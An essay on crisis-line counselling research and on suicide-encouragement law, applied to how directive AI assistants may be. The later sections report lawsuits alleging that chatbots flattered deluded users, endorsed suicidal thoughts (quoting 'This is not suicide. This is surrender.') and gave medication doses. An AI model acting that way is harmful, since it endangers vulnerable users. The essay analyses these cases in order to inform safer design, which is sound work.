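The classic study of how directive counsellors should be comes from two suicide prevention centres in Quebec. For *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers*, Mishara and Daigle (1997) had observers listen unnoticed to 617 calls from 263 suicidal people. Ethics committees had forbidden recording, so the observers coded the volunteer counsellors' 66,953 responses as they heard them, using 20 categories. When two observers coded the same 117 calls, their agreement (kappa) was 0.80, much higher than for most schemes for labelling chatbot replies.

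In the average call, 34% of the counsellor's responses expressed acceptance, 26% were questions or other attempts to explore the situation, and 15% gave information, suggestions or advice. A statistical program sorted the calls into two groups by their mix of responses. Mishara and Daigle named one group "Rogerian", after the psychologist Carl Rogers, whose method relies on accepting clients and following their lead. These calls contained more acceptance and approval, while the "directive" calls contained more questions and advice. "Directive" therefore has a wider meaning here than in rules for an assistant, because a counsellor who asked many questions and urged nothing could fall into the directive group.

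| Outcome | Less directive calls (391) | More directive calls (226) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood eased | 64 of 390 (16%) | 21 of 224 (10% in the paper) |
| Urgency of the suicide risk fell | 96 of 341 (28%) | 42 of 167 (25%) |
| Caller made an agreement | 281 (72%) | 137 (61%) |
| Caller is known to have kept it | 221 (57%) | 111 (49%) |
| Caller hung up | 44 (11%) | 46 (20%) |
| Caller is known to have attempted suicide afterwards | 3 | 0 |

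The agreement was a promise not to attempt suicide and to take further steps, such as contacting the centre again. The less directive calls did better on mood, agreements and hang-ups. The difference in urgency was not statistically significant. The three attempts don't show that the less directive style is less safe, because if both styles were equally safe, all three would still fall in the larger, less directive group about a quarter of the time.

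The findings warrant caution for several reasons. Counsellors ask about risk near the start of a call, so if the caller hangs up after four minutes, the call may be mostly questions. It would then count as directive because it was short, even if the questions had nothing to do with why the caller left. Mishara and Daigle found basically the same two groups when they excluded calls of a minute or less, but this doesn't address calls that ended after four. The observers who rated a caller's mood had also heard how the counsellor spoke, which could have influenced their ratings. Many people also called more than once, so the 617 calls provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

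The directive calls also contained more responses coded as rejection, so callers may have hung up because they felt rebuffed rather than because they were given directions. Oddly, these calls also contained more reflection, a standard Rogerian technique in which a counsellor repeats back what the caller has expressed.

Even on the gentlest calls in Mishara and Daigle's study, volunteers asked pointed questions about risk and suggested an agreement, so the study didn't compare direction with no direction. Mishara and Daigle warn against a purely Rogerian style and note that centres usually teach counsellors to be very directive when the risk is high, with phrases such as "Put down the gun". Their result supports being mostly accepting but giving directions at a few points where they matter.

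### From listening to solving the problem

A larger American project, also led by Mishara, complicates the case for simply listening. *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007) reports on 2,611 monitored calls to 14 centres. The centres varied greatly in what their counsellors did and how well they did it. A companion paper linked counsellors' behaviour to the outcomes of 1,431 crisis calls. Callers did better when counsellors showed empathy and respect, were supportive, made good contact and worked with them to solve problems. Active listening, such as paraphrasing and reflecting feelings, didn't predict better outcomes.

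This may not contradict the Quebec study, because the less directive calls there stood out for acceptance and approval, not for reflection. Both studies fit the idea that warmth helps callers, while repeating their words back to them does little by itself.

In collaborative problem solving, the counsellor and the caller work out together what to do. A counsellor might ask the man who has tablets in his kitchen what got him through the last bad night, hear that he went to his sister's, and ask whether he could go there now. This leads to a specific action that was the man's own idea. If the counsellor had started by telling him to go to his sister's, he could have objected that she was asleep.

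The best moment to give directions may depend on how far the conversation has got. Cox, Wojcik and colleagues (2021), in *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises*, coded every turn in 269 online chats with suicidal adults. In chats where the crisis was resolved, counsellors moved from mostly listening to mostly problem solving, though the shift slowed in the middle. In the unresolved chats, they began the same way but then turned back towards listening.

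Counsellors may have gone back to listening because the client had rejected every suggestion. In that case, the lack of progress caused the change in style, so the pattern doesn't mean that counsellors should never go back to listening. The pattern is still useful for anyone reviewing transcripts, because it shows that an average over a whole conversation can mislead. Two chats could each be half listening and half problem solving, even if one began with advice and the other ended with it.

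Callers rate crisis lines much more highly than observers do. In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers about two weeks after their calls, and 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves (69.6% a lot, 18.5% a little). In Quebec, the volunteers' own ratings of urgency fell in only 27% of calls. Callers may benefit in ways that a listener can't hear by the end of a call. They may also rate the call generously because someone was kind to them when they were in distress.

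The 88.1% also leaves out the hardest calls. Counsellors asked for permission to pass on a caller's details only at the end of a call, and they didn't ask callers who needed emergency services, so people who hung up or received the most forceful treatment had no chance to give their opinion.

Callers who felt that their counsellor had treated them as a partner in solving problems were more likely to say the call had stopped them from killing themselves. They were also less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. The second result is more persuasive, because a grateful caller might praise both the counsellor and the call but has less reason to misreport later suicidal thoughts. But people who were already recovering may have found it easier to work with a counsellor.

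The results for safety plans were mixed. Among callers who had made a plan for future crises, 73.4% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57.1% of those who hadn't. But suicidal thoughts returned about as often in both groups. A plan could still help people survive such thoughts, which is its purpose, without preventing them. Showing that plans help people survive would require following far more people for far longer.

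### Asking before advising

A counsellor who wants to give advice without provoking resistance can ask permission first. This comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people act by working through their mixed feelings. Most people who think about suicide also have some reasons to live, and many who refuse treatment half believe it would help. The counsellor draws out those reasons instead of supplying them. The theory is that people argue against pressure but tend to believe what they hear themselves say.

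When the counsellor has something to recommend, she first asks permission, for example by saying "Would it be all right if I told you what has helped other people?" A caller who agrees has chosen to hear the advice, so it should threaten his freedom less and cause less reactance. If he refuses, he would probably have ignored the advice, and she can go back to asking questions. This method is wrong for someone who has just taken an overdose.

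The evidence that motivational interviewing improves crisis chats is weak. Janssen and colleagues compared chats on the Dutch line before and after the same counsellors attended about seven hours of workshops on the method. The 756 visitors in the study felt somewhat better after their chats, but those who chatted after the training improved no more than those who chatted before it. The estimated difference was 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the data rule out a difference much larger than a third of a point.

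The counsellors may not have learned the method well enough for the study to test it fairly. They mostly used the right techniques, but they didn't get visitors to talk enough about their own reasons for change, which is supposed to make the method work. The study also didn't test the permission question separately. Asking it is a sensible courtesy with a plausible rationale, but nobody has shown that it keeps suicidal people safer.

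There is better evidence that training of some kind matters. Janssen and colleagues describe a randomised trial on the US Lifeline in which callers' suicidality and hopelessness fell more when their counsellors had taken a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training. Most other studies in this area are correlational. But the trial tested the whole course, so it is hard to tell whether firmness, warmth or something else made the difference.

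### When the caller refuses help

Counsellors can wait too long to intervene when a caller is dying. Observers monitoring American calls for the 2007 project heard 33 in which a suicide attempt was in progress. According to the summary in Gould and colleagues' 2016 paper, counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in 6 of these cases, and the caller changed their mind in 8 others. The other 19 calls ended with no observed reduction in risk. Drapeau notes that counsellors took no steps to start a rescue in ten instances.

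The observers knew only what they heard, so some of these 19 callers may have survived or got help elsewhere. But it is hard to defend a service that loses contact with most of the people who call it during an attempt. Centres also disagreed about when to act. Drapeau cites figures from 2007 for four centres, where staff sent emergency help on 0.5% to 8.5% of calls, depending on the centre. The callers may have differed too, but probably not by that much.

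The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Lifeline Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010) was a response to these findings. It has three main elements:

- Active engagement means talking openly with callers about suicide and getting them to help keep themselves safe.
- The least invasive intervention is the mildest step that will keep the caller alive. A counsellor would rather have a caller hand the tablets to a neighbour than send a crisis team, and would rather send a crisis team than the police.
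- Active rescue means sending help without the caller's consent. Counsellors must do this if, despite their best efforts, a caller at imminent risk can't or won't take steps to stay alive.

When an attempt is already in progress, the counsellor should try to get consent but must not wait for it.

The centres had to follow the policy from the end of January 2012, and the 2016 study uses data from the following months. At eight centres, 132 counsellors filled in a form after each call in which they judged the caller to be at imminent risk. They reported 491 such calls.

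| What happened | Share of the 491 calls |
|---|---|
| Caller agreed to at least one protective step | 76.4% |
| Caller acted to reduce the risk, for example by making a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to a follow-up | 28.9% |
| Caller agreed to involve someone else | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to get rid of the means | 13.2% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| Counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's agreement | 24.6% |

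The categories overlap, because a caller might agree to one step and refuse another. But most people whom counsellors thought likely to die soon agreed to take some step to reduce the danger, which suggests that such people don't always need orders.

Ninety-nine of the calls involved an attempt in progress, and emergency services went out on 76.8% of them. In a study by Gould's group from before the policy, the figure was 37.9% for callers who had taken some action to kill themselves just before calling. The policy may well have caused much of the increase. But the two studies selected their calls differently, and in the later one counsellors reported on their own work, knowing that researchers would read their reports.

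Callers who engaged well with the counsellor were much less likely to have help forced on them, which is called active rescue. It happened on 18.2% of calls with high engagement and 53.7% of those with low engagement. A good relationship probably makes force less necessary, but part of the difference may arise because some callers who need an ambulance, such as those losing consciousness, are hard to engage.

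Counsellors' experience may matter as well. Volunteers carried out active rescues on 42.7% of their imminent-risk calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff, and worked far fewer hours a week. Someone who rarely takes such calls may turn to the strongest measure sooner. Gould and colleagues could not tell whether the paid staff were more skilled or sometimes too relaxed about danger.

The current rules keep most of this. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to look for the least invasive step that can keep the person safe, and lets them send emergency services against a caller's will only as a last resort. A supervisor must be available at all hours and review every case in which a centre asked for emergency services, ideally within 72 hours. The policy was due for review in May 2026, but the 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still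 lists the 2024 version as the latest.

Involuntary help is rare across all calls. In figures Drapeau collected from centres between late 2019 and 2023, 16,402 of nearly two million calls, or under 1%, involved it, although centres didn't all record such cases in the same way.

Critics still object to intervening without a caller's consent. As Mad in America reported, the Lifeline dropped the term "active rescue" when it revised its policy in 2022, but a former crisis line director said that little had changed in practice. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all interventions without consent. Samaritans, the British helpline, has traditionally left decisions to the caller, including the decision to die.

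The critics are right that a forced rescue can be traumatic and can deter people from seeking help again, and the Lifeline accepts this. Someone who expects the police may not call, or may call and lie about having a plan. But the 19 unresolved calls show the risk of the opposite policy. None of these studies can establish how many lives forced rescues save or how many people they frighten away. Gould and colleagues could not check whether counsellors had judged the risk correctly, or whether the rescued callers would otherwise have died.

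### What carries over to an assistant

A text-only assistant can't hear a slurred voice or someone crying. This is probably its smallest handicap, because counsellors on chat and text lines can't hear these things either. They make up for it by putting their impressions into words. In *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services*, a young person describes caregivers who scream insults about their gender identity and sexual orientation. The counsellor writes that it sounds hard to be happy in a home where people behave like this. The young person, who had not mentioned being unhappy, then discloses active thoughts of suicide. By describing an impression, the counsellor achieved more than an early instruction to seek help might have.

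An assistant's inability to send help is harder to make up for. Counsellors can hold back because they can see a caller's number, consult a supervisor and send an ambulance if needed. On the 99 calls with an attempt in progress, counsellors sent emergency services 76 times, including 47 times without the caller's collaboration. An assistant could only have told those 47 people to call an ambulance themselves, and many would presumably have refused or been unable to.

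An assistant that copies a counsellor's restraint but lacks a counsellor's fallback options may hold back for too long. It has more reason than a counsellor to ask early whether the user has already done something to harm themselves and, if so, to say plainly what to do. It can also try to involve another person, as counsellors did on a quarter of the imminent-risk calls. Its developer's rules should specify which protective directives it must give.

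Crisis centres have to check that emergency help reached the caller, because sometimes it doesn't. The 2010 policy cites a New York centre where nearly a third of the callers for whom staff had sent help were never seen or taken to hospital. An assistant that gives someone a phone number and ends the conversation has far less information about what happened than that centre did. It could at least stay in the conversation and ask whether the user has got through.

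An assistant that can't start a conversation can't call back the next day. This matters because an earlier study, cited in Gould and colleagues' 2025 paper, found that 80% of callers who received follow-up calls believed the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. An assistant with a memory could ask how things are when the user next opens it, but the users most at risk may not come back.

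Someone who rings 988 expects a question about suicide, and the Lifeline can require its counsellors to ask everyone. People also use assistants for other reasons, and an assistant can't ask every student who wants help with an essay about suicide. It first has to notice signs of danger, and it will miss some. Many of its users also return every day to what feels like the same companion, whereas people who ring a crisis line speak to whoever picks up. The closest comparison is the repeat callers in Quebec. The less directive style was associated with a greater fall in urgency among other callers, but not among repeat callers.

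Acceptance may be the most dangerous thing for an assistant to copy badly. A Rogerian counsellor accepts the caller's despair without agreeing that he should die. A model that has learned to please its users may use much the same words to accept a feeling as to endorse an act. A developer who reads the Quebec study and instructs an assistant to be warmer and less directive could end up with one that tells a suicidal user his decision makes sense. The Quebec volunteers never had to be told where acceptance stopped, because on every call they tried to get the caller to promise to stay alive.

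## What the law says about urging a person to act

A counsellor who told a caller to die would lose her job, and the police might question her. Whether she had committed a crime would depend on the state or country she worked in, and on whether she had merely encouraged the caller, told him how to do it, or pressed him after he changed his mind. Judges and legislators drew these distinctions for cases about people. None of them fits an AI assistant neatly, but lawyers now use the same precedents to argue about chatbots.

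### Four American cases about people

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from punishing most speech, including speech in favour of violence. In Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating a crime only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A prosecutor therefore has to prove intent, imminence and likelihood. Four years later, in Hess v. Indiana, the Court protected a demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", partly because he wasn't addressing anyone in particular.

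Under the Brandenburg test, the government can punish speech that is intended and likely to incite imminent lawless action. An assistant's reply is directed at one person, and "do it tonight" urges imminent action. But suicide is not a crime in most of the United States, so urging it is not urging a lawless act. The test therefore fits an assistant that tells a user to attack someone much better than one that tells a user to kill himself.

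Advocating a crime is also different from explaining how to commit one. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people for money, following at least 20 instructions from a manual called *Hit Man*, as McHugh recounts. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting murder. In Rice v. Paladin (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not block the suit, and Paladin later settled for an undisclosed sum in the millions. Paladin had helped the families' case by conceding, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended the book to help murderers, though it expected to win on free speech grounds anyway. An AI company is unlikely to concede the same. The judges added that a jury could have inferred the intent from the book itself, but the book was written for would-be killers, unlike a general-purpose assistant.

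In 2014 Michelle Carter, who was 17, urged her boyfriend by text and phone to kill himself. On the day he died, he got out of the truck where he was attempting suicide and told her he was having second thoughts. She told him to get back in. Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter. A judge convicted her in 2017 and sentenced her to 15 months. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 in Commonwealth v. Carter.

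The judge based the conviction on that last instruction, which Carter gave after the victim had already drawn back, and on her failure to call for help, rather than on the many earlier messages. Involuntary manslaughter requires only reckless conduct, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Carter wanted him dead.

William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged people he met to kill themselves. Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide. In State v. Melchert-Dinkel (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging as violations of free speech. It kept the ban on assisting, which it interpreted as giving a particular person what they need to kill themselves. Words alone can count as assisting if they are instructions. The court also rejected the state's incitement argument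 because suicide was legal. A trial court later convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the suicide of an Englishman.

Carter told her boyfriend to "get back in" without teaching him anything, and in Minnesota that might have counted only as encouragement. A calm list of steps could count as assistance there, even if it didn't urge the person to act. American law therefore has no single boundary that a developer could copy into its rules. But the two cases suggest that replies carry the most legal risk when they supply a method or push someone who is hesitating.

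### Encouraging or assisting suicide in England and Wales

Section 2 of the Suicide Act 1961, as Parliament amended it in 2009, makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide or attempted suicide, intending to encourage or assist it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The offence can be committed even if nobody attempts suicide, and the accused need not know who will read the words. The Online Safety Act 2023 added a similar offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years.

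The English offence treats encouragement and assistance alike, so the distinction between them, which decided the Minnesota case, does not affect guilt, though it may affect the sentence. Calloway argues that terms such as "encourage" and "assist" are ambiguous enough to make both prosecution and sentencing subjective, and finds that the acts they describe differ in how much blame they deserve.

The Madison family say ChatGPT replied, "This is not suicide. This is surrender." If a person had written that, a prosecutor could argue that it was capable of encouraging suicide, but would still have to prove that the writer intended it to encourage suicide.

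### Why intent is the obstacle

Intent is hardest to prove when no human wrote the words. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent, which AI cannot currently have. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone at the company had it. An engineer who trained a model on users' ratings may have made it too likely to agree with them, but she did not mean it to tell a particular man to die and probably never saw the conversation.

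Recklessness is easier to imagine. If a company's own tests showed that its assistant sometimes urged suicidal users to kill themselves, and its managers released it anyway, they would have ignored a known risk, which is roughly what recklessness means. But they would know only that this would probably happen to someone, whereas Carter knew what was happening to a particular person while it happened.

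Some families have tried to use criminal statutes in civil suits. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a plaintiff can use the breach of a safety statute to show that the defendant was careless. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* identifies four suits against OpenAI that apply this doctrine to California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. One of the four also invokes the state's manslaughter statute. Because the ban covers only deliberate acts, the families again face the problem of proving intent, so these negligence per se claims may be their weakest.

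Under AB 316, a 2025 California statute, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. In California civil suits, this closes part of the responsibility gap that Löhr described. The statute doesn't establish that anyone intended the harm, and a company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the death.

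### Defective products and careless companies

Most plaintiffs avoid having to prove intent by suing over the product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm a defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. The defect may be a flawed design or a missing warning. Negligence requires more, because the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and fell short of it, but not that it meant to harm anyone.

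In February 2026 a California judge combined twelve suits against OpenAI into San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the suit includes strict liability, negligence and consumer law claims.

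A plaintiff can claim that an assistant's design was defective because it flattered a deluded user for weeks or failed to end a conversation, even if it never told him to do anything. A developer that banned only directives would still be exposed to such claims. This matters because the logs Moore and colleagues studied contained far more endorsements of delusions than encouragements to violence or self-harm.

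Plaintiffs still have to show that the defect caused the harm, and companies also dispute whether they could have foreseen it. In one suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence seems stronger for a stranger's crime than for a suicide that a user has spent weeks discussing with the assistant.

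*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful, and their examples include dangerous medical advice and a failure to discourage suicide. Because a deception claim concerns what the company told its customers, a state may not have to prove that a particular reply led to a particular death. A company that advertises its safeguards for people in crisis therefore takes on a legal risk if they don't work.

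### What the court decided in Garcia

The most important free speech ruling on AI assistants so far came in the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando mostly refused (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025).

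At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim. In considering the free-speech defence, Conway first held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer. She then wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

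The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway said it had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" resembled protected expression in legally relevant ways. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 social media case, in which Barrett wondered whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful is still making its own expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that tool's decisions.

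Conway refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but she left the company free to raise that defence again with better arguments and more evidence. Newspapers often report the ruling as a rejection of the defence.

On product liability, she separated the app from what its characters expressed:

| Allegations about content | Allegations about design |
|---|---|
| Sexual conversations with a minor | No check on users' ages |
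| Characters' remarks about suicide | No way to report a problem |
| | Characters with human mannerisms |
| | No way for users to exclude indecent content |

Character.AI counted as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned its design, since courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products. The character's plea to "come home" was therefore not itself a defect, and Garcia had to argue that the harm came from the design. That was easy to argue under Conway's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which would cover almost any bad reply from a chatbot.

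Conway also let Garcia's negligence claim proceed, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk. She kept Google in the case because it allegedly made a component of the app and aided Character Technologies. A company that supplies a model for someone else's app may therefore be sued along with the app's operator. Conway dismissed the claim that depended most on outrageous conduct, which was that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

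The law professor Eric Goldman made the sharpest criticism in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025). He argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is whose speech they are. He also calls the line between an app's defects and its expression illusory, since nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He is right about the line in the hardest cases, such as an app's tendency to tell despairing users what they want to hear. That tendency is a design choice, as a missing age check plainly is, but it exists only in the app's words.

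Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring one. That argument became harder to defend a month later, when the Supreme Court ruled in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton that Texas could require age checks on pornography sites. The Court did not decide whether a state could require them for chatbots.

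Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal the ruling immediately, and a free-speech group supported the request, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case ended in January 2026 with a settlement on undisclosed terms, before an appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling still stands, but other courts don't have to follow it. The settlement shows only that both sides preferred it to a trial.

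### The right to receive information

Eugene Volokh, a constitutional law scholar who filed a brief supporting Character.AI, told McHugh that the First Amendment protects a right to receive information as well as a right to share it. His example was a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court sided with Corliss Lamont, a left-wing activist whose foreign mail the Post Office had been holding back as "communist political propaganda". In *The Listener's First Amendment* (2026), Dobson Santiago points out that the senders were foreign governments with doubtful rights of their own, so the reader's right did not depend on the sender's. By that reasoning, a chatbot's lack of rights would not affect its users' right to receive what it writes.

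Volokh also asks who would decide which speech is likely to lead to violence. The digital-rights group EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue in their own brief that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. A law against all directives would have the same weakness, because "vote on Tuesday" and "join the strike" are directives.

Jay Edelson, who represents the Raine family, calls the companies' free-speech defence "really weak". He cites Carter to argue that a person can be held responsible for encouraging someone to die, and asks why a company should escape responsibility when its chatbot does the same.

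His answer doesn't refute the right to receive information, but it shows that this right doesn't settle much. Carter's boyfriend was free to read her messages, and that did not protect her. If Volokh is right, a chatbot's words deserve as much protection as a person's but no more, and a person could go to prison for writing some of what these chatbots allegedly wrote. Edelson's example is also limited, because Minnesota's highest court protected encouraging suicide even when the speaker intended a death.

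In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) makes a second argument, that AI companies exercise editorial control, much as a newspaper does, when they choose training data and decide where to put guardrails. This defence could hurt a company sued by a grieving family, because claiming the replies as its own editorial choices makes it harder to deny responsibility for them. Goldman notes that by relying on users' rights, Character Technologies avoided saying whether it was a publisher.

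As a compromise, Dobson Santiago proposes that the First Amendment should cover what a chatbot communicates but not how it functions. Content could still create liability under the ordinary rules for speech. He admits that the two often coincide, as when a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate and manipulative language. No court has settled the matter. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has told a federal court that free speech can't shield OpenAI in a suit over the shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The next important ruling may therefore concern violence rather than suicide.

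### Statutes written for AI

Legislators have not waited for the courts, and their statutes differ most in how they handle intent.

Texas's AI act, which took effect in January 2026, bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime. The ban is in a section of the Texas Business and Commerce Code titled *Manipulation of Human Behavior*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and a company first gets 60 days to fix a violation. The ban would cover a chatbot built to talk people into suicide, but probably not an ordinary assistant that does so because it learned to agree with its users, which is what most of the lawsuits describe.

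The act covers more kinds of speech than the Texas law that applies to people. The Texas Penal Code's *Aiding Suicide* offence applies to someone who aids a suicide with intent, and doesn't mention encouragement. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 4501*, a 2019 bill, would have added the word "incites", but the offence still didn't include it in 2025.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law took effect in January 2026,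 and annual reports are due from July 2027. Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243* explains that anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

California's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but excludes those used only for purposes such as customer service, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). A general assistant that remembers its users could well qualify, even if its maker sells it for office work.

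SB 243 is unusual in requiring something close to an instruction meant to protect the user. But it prohibits content by topic, so it probably would not cover an instruction to stop taking lithium or to leave a husband tonight. A cautious operator might also block sober descriptions of warning signs because they concern suicide.

Several states restrict AI therapy. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and licensed therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with their clients. Nevada forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental health care. California's AB 489 forbids developers to state or imply that a licensed health professional is providing the AI's output, as Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains. These laws mostly concern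 the role an assistant appears to play. A self-described AI psychiatrist could break AB 489 even when it tells someone to call their prescriber, while an assistant that claims no qualifications might not break it by telling someone to stay off their medication.

A lawsuit from autumn 2026 may test whether an assistant can practise medicine without claiming to be a doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* reports that David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, accuses OpenAI of violating California law. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Under the five questions used to sort replies, the dosing instructions would count as directives and the reassurance as an endorsement.

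The European Union's AI Act comes closest to dropping the requirement of intent. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It separately bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability to the same effect. Both bans apply even if nobody intended that effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

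However, bad advice is not always manipulation, and the second ban covers only vulnerability due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. The Act's preamble refers to a definition of disability that requires a long-term impairment. A person with bipolar disorder would probably qualify, but someone whose partner left last week might not, although both could be vulnerable to harmful advice. The EU has also revised its product liability rules to cover software, and the new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

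Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where people see one another's posts. Ofcom, the regulator, has said that the Act covers chatbots that search several websites or let users share what the chatbot writes. A private conversation with an assistant that does neither could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to close this gap by extending the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Developers with British users should check the final wording and start dates before relying on that summary.

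Illegal content includes material that amounts to encouraging or assisting suicide, so intent matters here too. Under the 2023 Act, a service assessing automated content must consider the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the tool. For an assistant, that is presumably the developer, which rarely intends for its users to die. If the extended rules keep that test, they might not cover the replies that led to the extension.

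### Which replies each rule reaches

The table simplifies each rule and assumes that a company could be held to the standards courts have applied to people. No court has yet confirmed that assumption for most of the rules.

| Rule | Replies it reaches most clearly | Replies it probably misses | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement (Brandenburg) | Orders to commit a crime at once | Urging suicide where it is legal | Yes |
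| Aiding a crime (Rice) | Detailed steps for a crime | Approval without steps | Yes |
| Manslaughter in Massachusetts (Carter) | Orders to someone who has drawn back from suicide | Vague approval early on | No, recklessness is enough |
| Assisting suicide in Minnesota | Methods given to a particular person | Encouragement alone | Yes |
| Suicide Act, England and Wales | Encouragement or methods | Orders to stop a medicine | Yes |
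| Product liability | Any harmful reply traceable to a design defect | Ideas considered apart from the design | No |
| Negligence | Any reply whose harm was foreseeable | Harm nobody could have foreseen | No |
| Texas AI act | Encouragement of self-harm, violence or crime by a system built for it | The same words from a system that merely agrees too readily | Yes |
| California SB 243 | Suicide and self-harm content; requires crisis referrals | Dangerous orders on other subjects | No |
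| State limits on AI therapy | Therapy, or advice that seems to come from a professional | Everyday advice from a plain assistant | Mostly no |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative replies, or replies exploiting age or disability, that cause serious harm | Honest but bad advice | No, the effect is enough |
| UK online safety law | Illegal encouragement of suicide or serious self-harm | Harmful advice that is not a crime | Depends on the offence |

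## Deciding which directions an assistant may, must and must not give

The law leaves developers to decide most of what an assistant may, must and must never urge users to do. No statute stops an assistant from telling an adult to resign tonight, and few require anything like an instruction to seek help. The developer's decision depends mainly on how bad and how reversible the act is, whether it takes the user towards safety or away from it, what is known of the user's state, and how urgent the situation is.

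A rule-writer should judge whether an act is reversible by whether its consequences can be undone. Someone who stops taking lithium can start again the next week, but in the meantime she could have a manic episode and lose her savings or her marriage, which restarting the drug won't restore.

Whether an act makes a user safer depends on who is involved. "Don't tell him you're going" cuts a user off from help if "he" is her doctor, but it may protect her if he is a violent husband. A useful test is whether the act brings the user closer to help and gives her more time to think.

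The user's state is often the hardest thing to judge, and the topic of the conversation is a poor guide to it. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort more than 1.8 million user queries. Over a third of the information-seeking queries fell into areas the researchers consider high-risk, such as health, money and moral values. Their examples include both a question about the law when a 17-year-old refuses lifesaving treatment and "Foods high in protein". A rule that treated every health question as a warning sign would mostly inconvenience people with everyday questions, such as what to eat.

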